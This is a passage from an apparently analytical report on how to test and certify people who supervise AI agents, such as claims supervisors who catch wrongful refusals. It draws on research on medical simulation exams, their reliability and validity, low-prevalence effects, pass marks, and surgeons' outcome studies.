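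4. Judging one's own certainty (inferred). People are clearly bad at this, and a supervisor who feels sure has no reason to look again. It remains to be shown that those who judge their certainty better also catch more errors.
5. Stopping in time (untested). The experiments concerned finished work, or code that could do no harm while the participant thought about it. They give no indication of who would halt an agent that was sending out wrongful refusals every few seconds.

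## Whether a simulation test can measure those competencies

No existing test covers all the abilities in that ranking. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) reviewed 24 publications about measuring how well people use AI and found no validated test of whether a person can control an agent from start to finish, from granting it the fewest permissions it needs to checking that it did what it reports. Several tests cover parts of this process.

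Verí pooled three studies in which people both rated their own AI literacy and took a test of it. The ratings and scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.055 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). All three studies came from one research programme, and they tested knowledge about AI rather than skill in supervising it. Still, the result fits the finding that programmers felt confident about faulty code. An examiner probably has to watch candidates do the work, even though it would be cheaper to ask them how good they are. Medical researchers have studied tests of that kind closely.

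### Validity depends on the decision

Cook and Hatala explain that a test's validity depends on the decision somebody makes with the score. They give the example of a checklist for trainees who practise putting a needle into the lower spine of a dummy. There is reasonable support for using the checklist to decide who may try the procedure on a patient under supervision, but not for using it to certify neurologists to work alone. Similarly, a rough staged test might help an insurer choose which claims handlers need more training, since a mistake would waste only an afternoon on unneeded training. A regulator that used the same test to bar people from the job would need much stronger evidence.

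In 1989 the psychologist Samuel Messick proposed a framework that sorts such evidence into five kinds.

| Kind of evidence | What it concerns | Example for a test of claims supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the cases represent the work | Examiners take the faults from logs of what claims agents really get wrong |
| Response process | Whether the record reflects what the candidate did | Software logs which documents the candidate opened, and nobody has seen the cases beforehand |
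| Internal structure | Whether the parts of the test agree with each other | People who do well on one half of the cases also do well on the other half |
| Relationships with other variables | Whether scores match other measures that they ought to match | High scorers let fewer wrongful refusals through at work |
| Consequences | What the test does to people and to the work | Wrongful refusals fall after the insurer adopts the test, and claimants don't wait longer because good handlers failed it |

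The list does not show which evidence to collect first. Michael Kane's more recent framework helps with that by following a score to the decision it leads to. Suppose a candidate stops 15 of 20 wrongful refusals in a staged queue, and a board then lets her supervise hospital claims. The board has made four inferences, and any of them could be wrong:

1. Scoring: she really caught 15. Perhaps she rejected three of them for a mistaken reason and was lucky.
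2. Generalisation: she would have done about as well with 20 other faults. Perhaps most of these were wrong exclusions, and she is bad at noticing wrong dates.
3. Extrapolation: she would do about as well at work. Perhaps at work she has a quota, a slower screen and one fault in every 500 claims.
4. Decision: someone who performs like this should have the job, and someone who performs worse should not. Perhaps the people who fail are still better than whoever would replace them.

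Researchers often collect the evidence that is easiest to get. Cook and Hatala found that 73% of 417 studies of simulation tests compared experts with novices, and nearly half of those reported no other evidence. Such comparisons are weak evidence because a test that was meant to measure stitching but actually measured sterile technique would still separate senior surgeons from students, since the surgeons are better at both. The finding that advanced programmers caught more silent faults than beginners is weak evidence for the same reason, and finding no difference would have been more informative.

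### Eighteen anaesthesiologists in two crises

A persistent problem in medical testing is that good performance on one task often does not predict good performance on another. Sinz, Banerjee and colleagues measured this among practising anaesthesiologists in *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians* (2021). Of the 263 who took part in a larger study during maintenance-of-certification courses, 18 volunteered to take charge of a second simulated emergency.

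All 18 treated a mannequin simulating heart and circulatory failure caused by a local anaesthetic. Ten also handled malignant hyperthermia, a dangerous reaction to anaesthesia, and the other eight handled hidden bleeding during an operation. They were certified specialists with about eight years' experience on average, and the researchers chose crises that any of them should be able to manage.

Two raters scored each video on a nine-point scale, once for behaviour (vigilance, decisions, communication and teamwork) and once for technical performance. Raters had two days of training and individual coaching, and had to match agreed scores on reference videos. Two of the nine candidates did not qualify. Those who qualified agreed with each other fairly well, with correlations of 0.69 for behaviour and 0.57 for technical performance.

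But a doctor's score in one crisis barely predicted the same doctor's score in the other, with a correlation of 0.21 for behaviour and 0.22 for technical performance. Behaviour was no more consistent across the two crises than technical performance, though Sinz and colleagues had expected it to be, since clear communication ought to help in any emergency.

To work out how many cases a test would need, they used generalisability theory, which divides the variation in scores by its source. Person variance comes from lasting differences between doctors, which is what the examiner wants to measure. Person × task variance arises because some doctors do better in one crisis and others in another. Person × rater variance arises because raters rank the doctors differently. The rest is error. With nT cases (tasks) and nR raters:

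reliability = person / (person + person×task/nT + person×rater/nR + error/(nT×nR))

Reliability is how consistent a person's score would be with other cases or raters. Testers usually want at least 0.70, or 0.80 when the stakes are high. The table uses the published variances for the behaviour scores.

| | Anaesthetic toxicity and hyperthermia (10 doctors) | Anaesthetic toxicity and bleeding (8 doctors) |
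|---|---|---|
| Person | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| Person × task | 2.14 | 1.21 |
| Person × rater | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| Error | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Reliability, 2 cases and 2 raters | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Reliability, 10 cases and 2 raters | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Reliability, 20 cases and 2 raters | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Highest possible with 2 raters | 0.84 | 0.60 |

For ten cases and two raters in the first group, the calculation is:

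1.10 / (1.10 + 2.14/10 + 0.42/2 + 0.81/20) = 1.10 / 1.56 ≈ 0.70

Sinz and colleagues concluded that a test would need more than 20 scenarios with two raters to reach a reliability of 0.70. Their figures for the first group are better, with ten scenarios enough for behaviour and 18 for technical performance. In the second group, reliability with two raters can never pass 0.60 for behaviour or 0.67 for technical performance, however many scenarios are added. More scenarios shrink the person × task term towards zero, but the two raters' disagreement about particular doctors stays at 0.93/2.

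That ceiling exists because the formula assumes that the same two people rate a doctor on every case. If each case had a different pair of raters, the raters' preferences would largely average out. With the second group's variances, ten cases would then give a reliability of about 0.76 without any extra ratings.

Groups of ten and eight people are too small to establish how many cases a test needs. With 18 people, a correlation of 0.21 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. The two groups also scored very differently on the crisis they shared, averaging about 6 and about 3 for behaviour, so a few different volunteers might have changed the answer completely. The study still shows that one good performance is weak evidence about the next, because even a correlation of 0.6 would leave almost two-thirds of the variation in scores on the second crisis unexplained. Earlier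 research on medical students and trainees supports the same conclusion.

Examinations for trainees often need fewer cases. *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence* (2024) reports a reliability of 0.7 with eight stations for trainee surgeons and estimates that passing 0.8 would take 14, although only 13 people took the test. Sinz and colleagues cite a test of junior anaesthesia trainees that reached 0.81 with seven 15-minute scenarios. One likely reason is that trainees differ more from each other than certified specialists do, which raises the person variance. An examiner who tests only experienced claims handlers should expect to need more cases, as tests of certified specialists do.

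### Many short cases on a computer

Mohan, Switzer and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making*, gave emergency doctors many short cases instead of two long ones. They also compared the scores with the doctors' real decisions, which few researchers do.

The doctors worked at hospitals without a trauma centre, where they had to decide quickly whether to transfer injured patients to one. Between 30% and 70% of severely injured patients who first arrive at such hospitals stay there, largely because of doctors' decisions. The task resembles supervising an AI agent, because most cases need no intervention, a few need it badly, and false alarms waste a lot of resources.

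Each doctor had 45 minutes to treat 13 patients with severe injuries, 13 with minor injuries and 10 with other complaints, who served as distractions. Vital signs changed every ten seconds, and severely injured patients died if left untreated. The 45 doctors each finished an average of 20 of the 26 injury cases, at 2.6 minutes per case. The test needed no raters because the researchers could compare each transfer decision with professional guidelines.

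The doctors decided consistently. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well people's answers to similar cases agree, was 0.80 for minor injuries and 0.86 for severe ones. This doesn't contradict Sinz and colleagues, because every case required the same decision, whether to transfer the patient. Twenty claims with the same kind of wrong exclusion would also give a high alpha, but would not show whether the candidate notices wrong dates. Alpha also does not separate skill from caution, because a doctor who transfers nearly everybody is consistent too.

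Mohan and colleagues had nearly four years of patient records for 38 of the doctors. They used the signal detection formulas given earlier to calculate each doctor's sensitivity and threshold in the test and in practice. Across the whole group, sensitivity in the test did not correlate with sensitivity in practice. Among doctors who saw at least ten severely injured patients a year, the correlation was 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.76. Among doctors who saw fewer, it was −0.26, with an interval from −0.87 to 0.50.

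The researchers had planned this split in advance, which makes the 0.46 more credible, but they had also planned to recruit 64 doctors. The low-volume result may be due more to the records than to the test. A doctor who sees five severe injuries a year has fewer than 20 on file, so two unusual patients could change their real-life score a good deal. The test may also have missed something about how these doctors decide. Examiners of AI supervisors would face the same uncertainty if an agent rarely made serious errors, because a supervisor's record would be too thin to check the test against.

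Weersink, Hall and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation versus real-world performance*, found a stronger correlation, 0.63, between 17 emergency medicine trainees' scores in staged resuscitations and supervisors' ratings of their performance in real ones. However, the trainees ranged from first year to fifth year, and a mixed group will show a correlation if the senior people do better in both settings. The trainees also helped choose which real cases their supervisors rated. A licensing board has to tell similar people apart, so the 0.46 correlation is probably the better guide.

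### Why alarms in a test differ from alarms at work

A doctor's threshold for transferring patients in the test did not predict their threshold in practice. The correlation was 0.22, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.51. Doctors were also far more willing to transfer patients in the test, where they transferred 84% of the severely injured and 37% of those with minor injuries. In practice, the median doctor transferred two of the nine severely injured patients they saw each year and 15 of the 579 with minor injuries.

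One probable reason is that severe injuries made up half of the injury cases in the test, but only about 1.5% of those in the records. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* (Miyazaki, 2015) found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Students looked for tools among pictures of other objects, as if checking baggage. When half of the displays contained a tool, they missed about 6% of the tools. When 2% did, the same students missed 33%, although they knew the percentage and had practised. Their false alarms fell from 2.7% to 0.1%.

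*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds were 1.8 standard deviations higher on average, a very large effect, but their sensitivity did not change reliably. The effect on thresholds may be somewhat exaggerated, because the smaller studies tended to report the largest shifts. It was also larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right, which supervisors at work seldom do. All of these studies involved searching images, and people who read an agent's logs may behave differently.

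Even the cases people practise on can shift their threshold for flagging a problem. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, had 290 users of a medical labelling app look for cancerous blood cells. For every user, 20% of the cells that needed labels were cancerous. The app also mixed in feedback images, for which it told users the right answer. When 50% of the feedback images showed cancer instead of 20%, users missed fewer cancerous cells among the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms. In the same way, a preparation course full of faulty claims could make a candidate unusually suspicious on exam day.

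Raising an alarm can also take less effort and have fewer consequences in a simulation than at work. Gaube and colleagues note that overseers interpret what they see partly by considering the consequences of errors and interventions. A doctor in the simulation could transfer a patient with very little effort. Mohan and colleagues had cut the available treatments and tests from about 250 in an earlier version to 25 to make the cases faster, and they suspect that removing this friction distorted the thresholds. A claims supervisor can likewise flag a refusal easily in an exam, while the same flag at work may mean ten minutes of writing and a question from the manager about the queue.

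Knowing that somebody is watching also makes people more careful, but perhaps not by much. Miyazaki filmed the students in one of two sessions and told them that a stranger would analyse the videos. At 2% prevalence, they missed 30.7% of tools with the cameras and 33.4% without. Sensitivity did not change significantly, but the threshold fell slightly. The effect of filming was tiny compared with the effect of rarity. But a candidate whose job depends on the result would presumably try harder than a filmed student, and can concentrate for three hours in a way that nobody can for a year. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) proposes that people miss rare targets largely because their attention drifts, which is hard to reproduce in a short exam.

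A test can therefore give some evidence of how well a supervisor tells bad actions from good ones, but very little evidence of how readily they will raise an alarm during routine work. A licensing board should not assume that a candidate who is cautious in the exam will be cautious on the job.

### Building the queue

These results suggest that the test should have many short cases, many kinds of faults, and far more sound cases than faulty ones. For clinical exams in which candidates move between timed stations, *Strengthening the planning and design of Objective Structured Clinical Examinations* (2024) recommends 10 to 20 stations of five to ten minutes each. A claims supervisor could get through many more cases, because most decisions take less than a minute.

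Examiners cannot make faults as rare in a test as they are at work. If one claim in 100 were faulty, a candidate would have to review 2,000 claims to meet 20 faults, which would take 11 hours even at twenty seconds each. If one in ten were faulty, 200 claims would be enough, and reviewing them at a minute each would take a little over three hours. Rarity seems to affect the threshold much more than sensitivity, so a test with more frequent faults should still measure sensitivity fairly well.

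The order of the cases matters too. If people relax after a correct result, as the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests, all candidates will score too high on an exam that groups its faults together. Examiners should place some faults after long runs of correct claims, not tell candidates how many there are, and give no feedback until the end.

Finding a silent fault takes time, so a test that allowed one minute per case would leave out the investigation that exposes it. A queue of claims can leave time for that investigation if the whole test has a time limit but the individual claims do not. The candidate approves most claims quickly and opens the full file for the few that look wrong, which also tests whether they choose the right ones to open.

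A few longer cases could test stopping and recovery, for which there is hardly any evidence yet. Verí suggests changing a fact while the agent is working and watching what the candidate does about the agent's permissions and plan. In another of Verí's scenarios, the agent has acted on a wrong assumption but an earlier, sound state still exists, and the candidate must choose whether to repair the damage, return to that state, start again or call for help. Two or three such scenarios would be useful for feedback, but performance varies too much from case to case for them to support a pass or fail decision by themselves.

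Software can record whether a candidate stopped a wrongful refusal, so most of the test would need no raters, and the calculation would not have to account for their disagreements. Software should also be able to score configurers. A candidate would set an agent's permissions and approval points, and the software would then run a scripted agent through 50 situations, counting the harmful actions that the settings allowed and the useful ones they blocked. This would measure the skill that was missing when nobody ruled out web forms before the false tip in Philadelphia. The candidate would have to configure several different agents, since someone who sets good limits for payments may overlook the risks of email.

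Candidates should also take the test on the screen they will use at work. More than half of the doctors who answered Mohan and colleagues' questionnaire felt frustrated during the simulation, and those who explained why in interviews usually blamed its controls. A candidate could therefore score low just because they couldn't find the right button. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that the display also affects how quickly people spot an agent's mistakes. A national examining body would therefore need a working copy of each employer's system, or have to use a generic screen that would predict performance at work less well. Employers could avoid this problem by running their own tests and having inspectors check them, as suggested earlier.

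### Leaked and outdated cases

A candidate who has heard that "the trick is the storm date" will catch that fault without any skill. Examiners usually guard against this by giving each candidate a different selection from a large bank of cases, which experts have reviewed and tried out on volunteers. For AI agents, examiners could build the bank from recorded runs, inserting a known fault into a sound run and changing the names, sums and dates each time. They would also need to vary the kind of fault, because candidates will tell each other which kinds to expect.

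Giving candidates different cases is unfair to those who draw harder ones. The reliability formula above leaves out case difficulty because the doctors it compared had all faced the same cases. Among the eight doctors with the bleeding patient, the difference in difficulty between the two crises accounted for 45% of the total variation in behaviour scores. If each doctor had instead drawn ten cases at random from a bank that varied as much in difficulty, reliability with two raters would have fallen from 0.52 to about 0.41. Examiners would have to measure the difficulty of every case first and give each candidate a similar mix.

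The bank would also go out of date. Verí warns that test questions about AI age quickly because the products change. A fault typical of a claims agent in the spring may disappear once its supplier replaces the model, and the new model will make mistakes not in the bank. Cases about the insurance policy itself should last longer.

### Where to set the pass mark

Any pass mark will fail some people who could do the job and pass some who can't. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants are competent and catch 80% of faults, while the other 20 are unsafe and catch 50%. Each reviews a queue that contains 20 faults, and the examiner has already excluded anyone who flagged too many sound claims.

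| Faults a candidate must catch (of 20) | Competent people who fail (of 80) | Unsafe people who pass (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 5 |
| 14 | 7 | 1 |
| 16 | 30 | Fewer than 1 |

The right pass mark depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Someone who wrongly fails loses work, and claimants wait longer because the insurer has one fewer supervisor. Someone who wrongly passes lets through 30 more of every 100 harmful actions than a competent colleague would. On these numbers, 14 is the best mark if wrongly passing a person does between about 3 and 12 times as much harm as wrongly failing one. For refused operations the ratio may well be above 12, which would justify a stricter mark. For spoiled food it may be below 3, in which case a strict test would do more harm than good.

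If everyone who fails at 14 may retake the test once with new cases, fewer than one of the 80 competent people fails both times, but the number of unsafe people who pass rises from about one to about two. With unlimited attempts, nearly everybody would eventually pass.

The example is also too optimistic, because it treats the 20 faults as independent. If they come in only four kinds, and people tend to catch either most faults of a kind or hardly any, the test is not much more informative than one with four faults. The programmers came close to this pattern, since most caught the billing error and hardly any caught the scheduling error. Examiners should therefore include as many kinds of fault as they can before adding more examples of each.

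Verí proposes considering rules that would automatically fail a candidate for a serious lapse, such as giving an agent permission to change records when its task is only to read them, however well the candidate scored elsewhere. Such a rule is sensible for mistakes that no competent person makes. But if competent people slip in this way once in 50 cases, about a third of them will do it at least once in a test with 20 chances. Before adopting such a rule, examiners should try it on supervisors whose work they already trust and see how many it would fail.

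## Whether passing a test predicts better results in practice

Even a reliable test with a sensible pass mark is little use unless the people who pass it get better results. Mohan and colleagues compared emergency doctors' decisions in a simulation with their decisions at work, not with their patients' outcomes. An insurer needs to know whether supervisors who pass let fewer wrongful refusals through. Nobody seems to have measured this for people who oversee AI agents, but surgeons and hospital doctors have taken such tests for long enough that researchers can compare their test results with their patients' outcomes.

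### Two explanations for the same difference

If certified supervisors catch more of an agent's errors than uncertified ones, studying for the certificate may have made them better, or better supervisors may have been more likely to get certified. The difference needn't matter to a patient choosing between a certified surgeon and an uncertified one, but it matters to a legislature, which wants to know what would happen if everyone had to be certified.

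An invented example shows how much certified and uncertified supervisors can differ even when the certificate is worthless. An insurer has 100 supervisors. Forty are conscientious and catch 70% of the agent's errors, and the other sixty catch 50%. The insurer offers a voluntary course that teaches nothing, and 30 of the conscientious supervisors and 10 of the others take it. The certified supervisors catch 65% of errors on average, and the uncertified ones catch 53%. If the insurer then makes the course compulsory, the overall average stays at 58%.

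An examination that some people fail can improve results without teaching anyone anything, by keeping out the weakest candidates. Whether it does depends on who, if anyone, replaces them. If an insurer cannot fill the posts and cuts the time supervisors spend on each claim from twenty seconds to ten, more wrongful refusals may get through, even though the remaining supervisors are better on average.

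| What researchers compare | What it can show | What can mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Certified and uncertified people | Whether certified people do better | The two groups may differ in age, ambition or employer |
| High and low scorers among people who took the same test | Whether the score says anything about later results | High scorers may get jobs in better workplaces |
| Results before and after a test became compulsory | Whether the requirement changed results | Other things changed at the same time |
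| Workplaces that a lottery assigned to have the requirement or not | Whether the requirement changed results | Chance, if there are too few workplaces or cases |

### Surgeons who passed a skills test

The Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery (FLS) test is the most useful case, because it is a simulation test that a profession made compulsory. In laparoscopic surgery, the surgeon works through small cuts with long instruments and watches a screen. Two American surgical societies launched FLS in 2004 to make sure that surgeons had the minimum knowledge, judgement and technical skill for basic laparoscopic operations (Falco, Dunaway and colleagues, 2025, *We’re talking about practice*). Candidates take a knowledge test and perform five tasks inside a training box: moving pegs, cutting out a pattern, tying something off with a loop, and tying stitches in two ways.

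The American Board of Surgery requires everyone who applies for its certificate to pass the Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery (FLS) test. The American Board of Obstetrics and Gynecology (ABOG) has required either FLS or an alternative since 2019–20, according to its *Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery (FLS)*. The American College of Surgeons and SAGES, the two societies behind the test, also want hospitals to consider it when they grant privileges, according to their *Joint Statement by the ACS and SAGES on FLS Completion*.

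FLS has since become more of an early training exercise than a final check. *A Joint Statement from SAGES and the ABS Advocating FLS Certification* (Seymour, Nepomnayshy and colleagues, 2025) recommends that trainees pass it by the end of their second year, and states that it "should not be viewed as a mastery assessment". The American Board of Surgery's *Booklet of Information* (2025) still lists FLS as a requirement. It adds that even the board's full certificate does not imply competence in every complex operation, and that local bodies are best placed to decide who may do what, so the board still relies on hospitals to grant privileges.

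Schwaitzberg and colleagues' *Threefold increased bile duct injury rate is associated with less surgeon experience* (2014) compared how often surgeons with and without FLS certification injured the duct that carries bile from the liver, the most feared complication of gallbladder removal. The study used private insurance claims for 53,632 operations between July 2009 and December 2010, and each surgeon's identification number to look up who had passed. Certified surgeons injured the bile duct in 0.47% of operations, and uncertified surgeons in 0.14%.

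The danger was three times as high with certified surgeons, but they were 38 years old on average and had practised for six years, while the others were 50 and had practised for almost 21. The board required the test only of new applicants, so the certificate was mostly a sign of youth. If a regulator introduced a credential for AI supervisors and exempted everyone already in the job, the certified supervisors would also be mostly newcomers, and a simple comparison might find that they missed more errors.

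The study also had little chance of detecting a benefit. The certified surgeons did only 1,748 operations and caused eight injuries, compared with the two or three expected at the uncertified surgeons' rate. Even if certification had been assigned at random, researchers would need about 31,000 operations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that it had halved the rate of such a rare injury.

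A before-and-after comparison avoids the problem of age, because trainees in both periods are beginners. *Association of Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery Certification With Outcomes of Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Dubina et al., 2018) compared trainees' gallbladder operations before and after FLS became mandatory. The researchers expected the requirement to make no significant difference to trainees' performance or patients' results, according to M3 India's summary of the article (2018). M3 India also questions whether FLS should still be a high-stakes examination now that laparoscopy is mainstream.

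This design has problems too. The number of laparoscopic operations American surgeons do during training rose from 142 to 275 over 18 years, so later trainees might have done better even without a test. A senior surgeon also normally supervises the trainee and can take over when something goes wrong, which protects the patient but hides much of the difference between good and poor trainees.

Steigerwald, Park and colleagues (2015), in *The Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery and LapVR evaluation metrics may not correlate*, had fourteen first-year trainees each do four of the five FLS tasks once and then remove the gallbladder of a live pig, with no senior surgeon intervening. Experienced surgeons who did not know the trainees' FLS scores rated the operations. The scores explained none of the variation in the ratings.

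With only 14 people, that result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5. Steigerwald and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that all the trainees were beginners, so their abilities differed too little for the test to distinguish them. Earlier studies that found a link included people with a wide range of experience.

The manual part of FLS may also be so easy that it doesn't separate strong candidates from weak ones. In *Undergraduate, Nonmedical Students can Pass the FLS Manual Skills Exam* (2020), 23 of 25 students who were not studying medicine completed every task at least once, after an average of 39 minutes' practice. If nearly everybody can pass a test, passing it does very little to predict who will do well.

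There is better evidence that practising for FLS helps. Seymour and colleagues cite a small randomised trial from 2010 in which junior trainees improved in the operating room after practising on the simulator until they reached a set standard. They also cite a comparison of trainees' ratings in the three months before and after passing FLS. Second-year trainees needed less supervision afterwards, but trainees normally improve over six months anyway.

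*Competency-based simulation training for procedural skills* (Vermylen, Cohen and Cook, 2025) reviewed research on simulation training in which learners must reach a defined standard. Compared with other simulation training, this kind had a large effect on tested skill but small effects on behaviour at work and on patients. Similarly, a supervisor of AI agents who trains on staged claims until she catches nine faults in ten will probably improve less on real claims than on staged ones.

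### The mistake that FLS does not test

Surgeons usually injure the bile duct because they mistake it for the smaller duct they mean to cut. Manual skill at moving pegs does not protect against this mistake. Schwaitzberg and colleagues point out that FLS has no content specific to bile duct injury, and they call for large-scale training and assessment to prevent it.

Surgeons have tried such training on a small scale. *SAGES safe cholecystectomy modules improve practicing surgeons' judgment* reports a trial that randomly assigned practising surgeons either to modules on safe gallbladder removal or to their usual continuing education. Before training and a month after assignment, the 41 surgeons interpreted images of bile ducts, worked through difficult cases and decided how to manage an injury. The researchers compared the surgeons' plans for the operation with those of 15 experts. The modules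 improved the surgeons' judgement. The trial was far too small to detect a reduction in injuries, which occurred in only about one in 650 operations in the insurance data.

The equivalent of FLS for an AI supervisor would be an exam on how language models work, what the EU AI Act requires and how to stop an agent. A claims handler could do well on it and still approve a refusal based on the wrong exclusion. An insurer worried about wrongly refusing hospital treatment should test its claims handlers on such refusals, with the evidence as hard to find as it usually is in the agent's work. A hospital worried about tenfold overdoses should likewise test whether its pharmacists find them among an agent's routine orders.

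### Judges who watch a real operation

Japan's Society for Endoscopic Surgery uses a test that is much closer to surgeons' work than FLS is. Since 2004, two judges have scored an unedited video of each applicant's operation without knowing whose it is. They score each step and whether the surgeon recognises the anatomy correctly, which is the kind of judgement that FLS left out. *Clinical impact of Endoscopic Surgical Skill Qualification System (ESSQS)* (Akagi, Endo and colleagues, 2020) reports that 537 of 1,114 applicants passed over four years. The judges' agreement was only 0.31 in the first year, but it improved after the society revised the criteria and held meetings to settle differences.

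Akagi and colleagues then used a national database to compare qualified surgeons with others. From 110,610 stomach operations of the relevant type between 2014 and 2016, they analysed 50,654, all planned laparoscopic operations for cancer. The table gives odds ratios, adjusted for differences between patients. A value below 1 means the problem was less common among the patients of qualified surgeons, or at busy hospitals.

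| Result after a stomach operation | Qualified surgeon compared with other surgeons | Hospital with at least 42 such operations a year compared with 17 or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.774 (95% interval 0.566 to 1.060) | 0.406 (0.280 to 0.588) |
| Leak where the surgeon joined the gut | 0.835 (0.723 to 0.964) | 0.777 (0.659 to 0.915) |
| Any complication | 1.042 (0.967 to 1.122) | 1.184 (1.084 to 1.292) |

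Leaks occurred in 1.7% of operations by qualified surgeons and 2.0% of those by other surgeons, a difference of about one leak per 320 operations. The difference in deaths was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval runs from 43% lower odds of death with a qualified surgeon to 6% higher, so a useful benefit remains possible. Survival was more clearly linked to the hospital's volume than to the surgeon's qualification.

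Nearly half of the qualified surgeons' operations took place at the busiest hospitals, compared with a quarter of the others'. Akagi and colleagues suspect that this overlap explains part of the pattern, so the hospitals may be partly responsible for the fewer leaks. In operations on the rectum, the difference in leaks narrowly missed statistical significance, and more of the qualified surgeons' patients had blocked bowels, perhaps because these surgeons took on more advanced cancers. A fair comparison of AI supervisors would also have to account for the difficulty of their work, because a sensible manager gives the hardest claims to the best people.

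The unqualified group also included both surgeons who had failed and surgeons who had never applied. Akagi and colleagues cite earlier research comparing only applicants, in which those who passed had fewer complications than those who failed. A difference in ambition between surgeons who apply and those who don't can't explain that result.

Researchers elsewhere have found larger gaps by rating videos of real operations. The review *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures* includes a 2013 study of stomach bypasses in 10,343 patients. Complications affected 5.2% of the highest-rated surgeons' patients and 14.5% of the lowest-rated surgeons' patients. In a 2015 study of 171 colon operations, complication rates were 8.7% for surgeons whose videos reached the pass mark and 25% for those whose videos did not. The bypass study compared the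 highest-rated surgeons with the lowest-rated, which makes its gap look larger than a gap between everyone who passes and everyone who fails.

### Exam scores, supervisors' ratings and deaths

The strongest evidence that a score can predict results comes from hospitalists, the doctors who care for patients in hospital. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) covers 6,898 hospitalists who finished training between 2016 and 2018. It examines 455,120 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme mainly for older people.

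Patients whose doctor scored in the top quarter on the certification exam were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days (confidence interval 3.1% to 13.0%) than patients whose doctor scored in the bottom quarter. They were also 9.3% less likely to be readmitted within seven days. About 3.5% of all patients died within a week, so the difference is roughly three fewer deaths per 1,000 stays. At 30 days, patients of the top-scoring doctors were only 3.5% less likely to have died, and readmissions did not differ significantly.

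Gray and colleagues controlled for the hospital, so in effect they compared doctors who worked at the same hospital with the same nurses and equipment. This removes the main doubt about the Japanese study. Patients also rarely choose their hospitalist, although a hospital might still assign its best doctors to particular shifts or wards.

The training supervisors' ratings predicted none of the results, even though they were based on several years of watching a doctor work rather than a single exam. Patients of highly rated doctors were 2.7% more likely to die within seven days than patients of poorly rated ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. The interval runs from 5.2% less likely to 10.6% more likely, so the study could have missed a small advantage for highly rated doctors. The ratings may have failed to predict results because training programmes judge doctors by different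 standards, while everyone takes the same exam.

An insurer should not certify a claims supervisor on the basis of a manager's opinion that she is careful. The manager probably sees how quickly she clears her queue and how well she gets on with colleagues, but rarely learns which wrongful refusals she let through.

But managers' views have some value. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* found that supervisors' ratings of professionalism and communication predicted how patients rated their doctors a year later. It also cites a study of surgeons in which supervisors' ratings had no link with complications. Supervisors seem much better at judging what they can see, such as how a doctor talks to people, than at predicting patients' medical outcomes.

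The hospitalist study compared doctors in the top quarter of exam scores with those in the bottom quarter. Most candidates pass the exam, so many doctors in the bottom quarter were certified too. The study therefore shows that scores help predict results in practice, but not that the pass mark is in the right place or that the exam made any doctor better. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) later found a similar link for its continuing assessment, but it compared scores with deaths in the two years before the assessment, so the assessment cannot have affected those deaths.

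Individual doctors also account for only part of what happens to patients. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, a study of the American medical licensing exams, attributed 5% of the variation in the likelihood of death to differences between doctors and 12% to differences between hospitals. Some of the difference between hospitals may arise because some treat sicker patients, but the figures are consistent with the argument that regulators should give workplaces at least as much attention as the people in them.

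### Who loses a licence

Certification is also associated with a lower risk of severe disciplinary action. The American Board of Surgery's *ABS Study Links Initial Certification to Risk of Receiving Severe Disciplinary Actions* (2020) describes a study by Jason Kopp and colleagues of 44,290 surgeons who had tried to get certified. Each year, state medical boards took severe action against the licences of about 0.8 in every 1,000 certified surgeons, compared with about 2.5 in every 1,000 who had tried and failed. Surgeons who passed at the first attempt had the lowest risk.

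Everyone in the study had wanted the certificate, so ambition alone cannot explain the difference. But few surgeons lose their licences, and most who give poor care keep theirs. Failing may also have pushed some surgeons into worse jobs with less support, so not having the certificate may itself have contributed to their problems.

A similar study, *Effectiveness of Written and Oral Specialty*, compared the exam results of 49,278 anaesthesiologists with their risk of disciplinary action. These doctors take a written exam on knowledge and then an oral exam in which they explain how they would manage a patient, including when the situation changes unexpectedly. Those who passed neither exam had 3.6 times the risk of disciplinary action of those who passed both at the first attempt. The risk was almost the same, at 3.5 times, for those who passed only the written exam.

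The most common reason for losing or restricting a licence was the doctor's own use of drugs or alcohol, which an exam in anaesthesia can hardly prevent. More likely, people who are organised, healthy and well supported tend both to pass exams and to stay out of trouble. The same would probably be true of AI supervisors, so a regulator should not assume that a new exam caused every difference between people who pass and people who fail.

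Written exams can be useful despite the anaesthesiology result, since the hospitalists' written exam did predict deaths. The anaesthesiology study recorded only passes and failures for the written exam, which discards most of the information in a score, and disciplinary action is a very different outcome from a patient's death. Its result is still a reason to be wary of certifying AI supervisors by multiple choice alone. The study also found that doctors with at least one unsatisfactory training report had three times the risk of discipline. A formal report that somebody is not good enough therefore deserves attention, even if finer rankings by supervisors do not.

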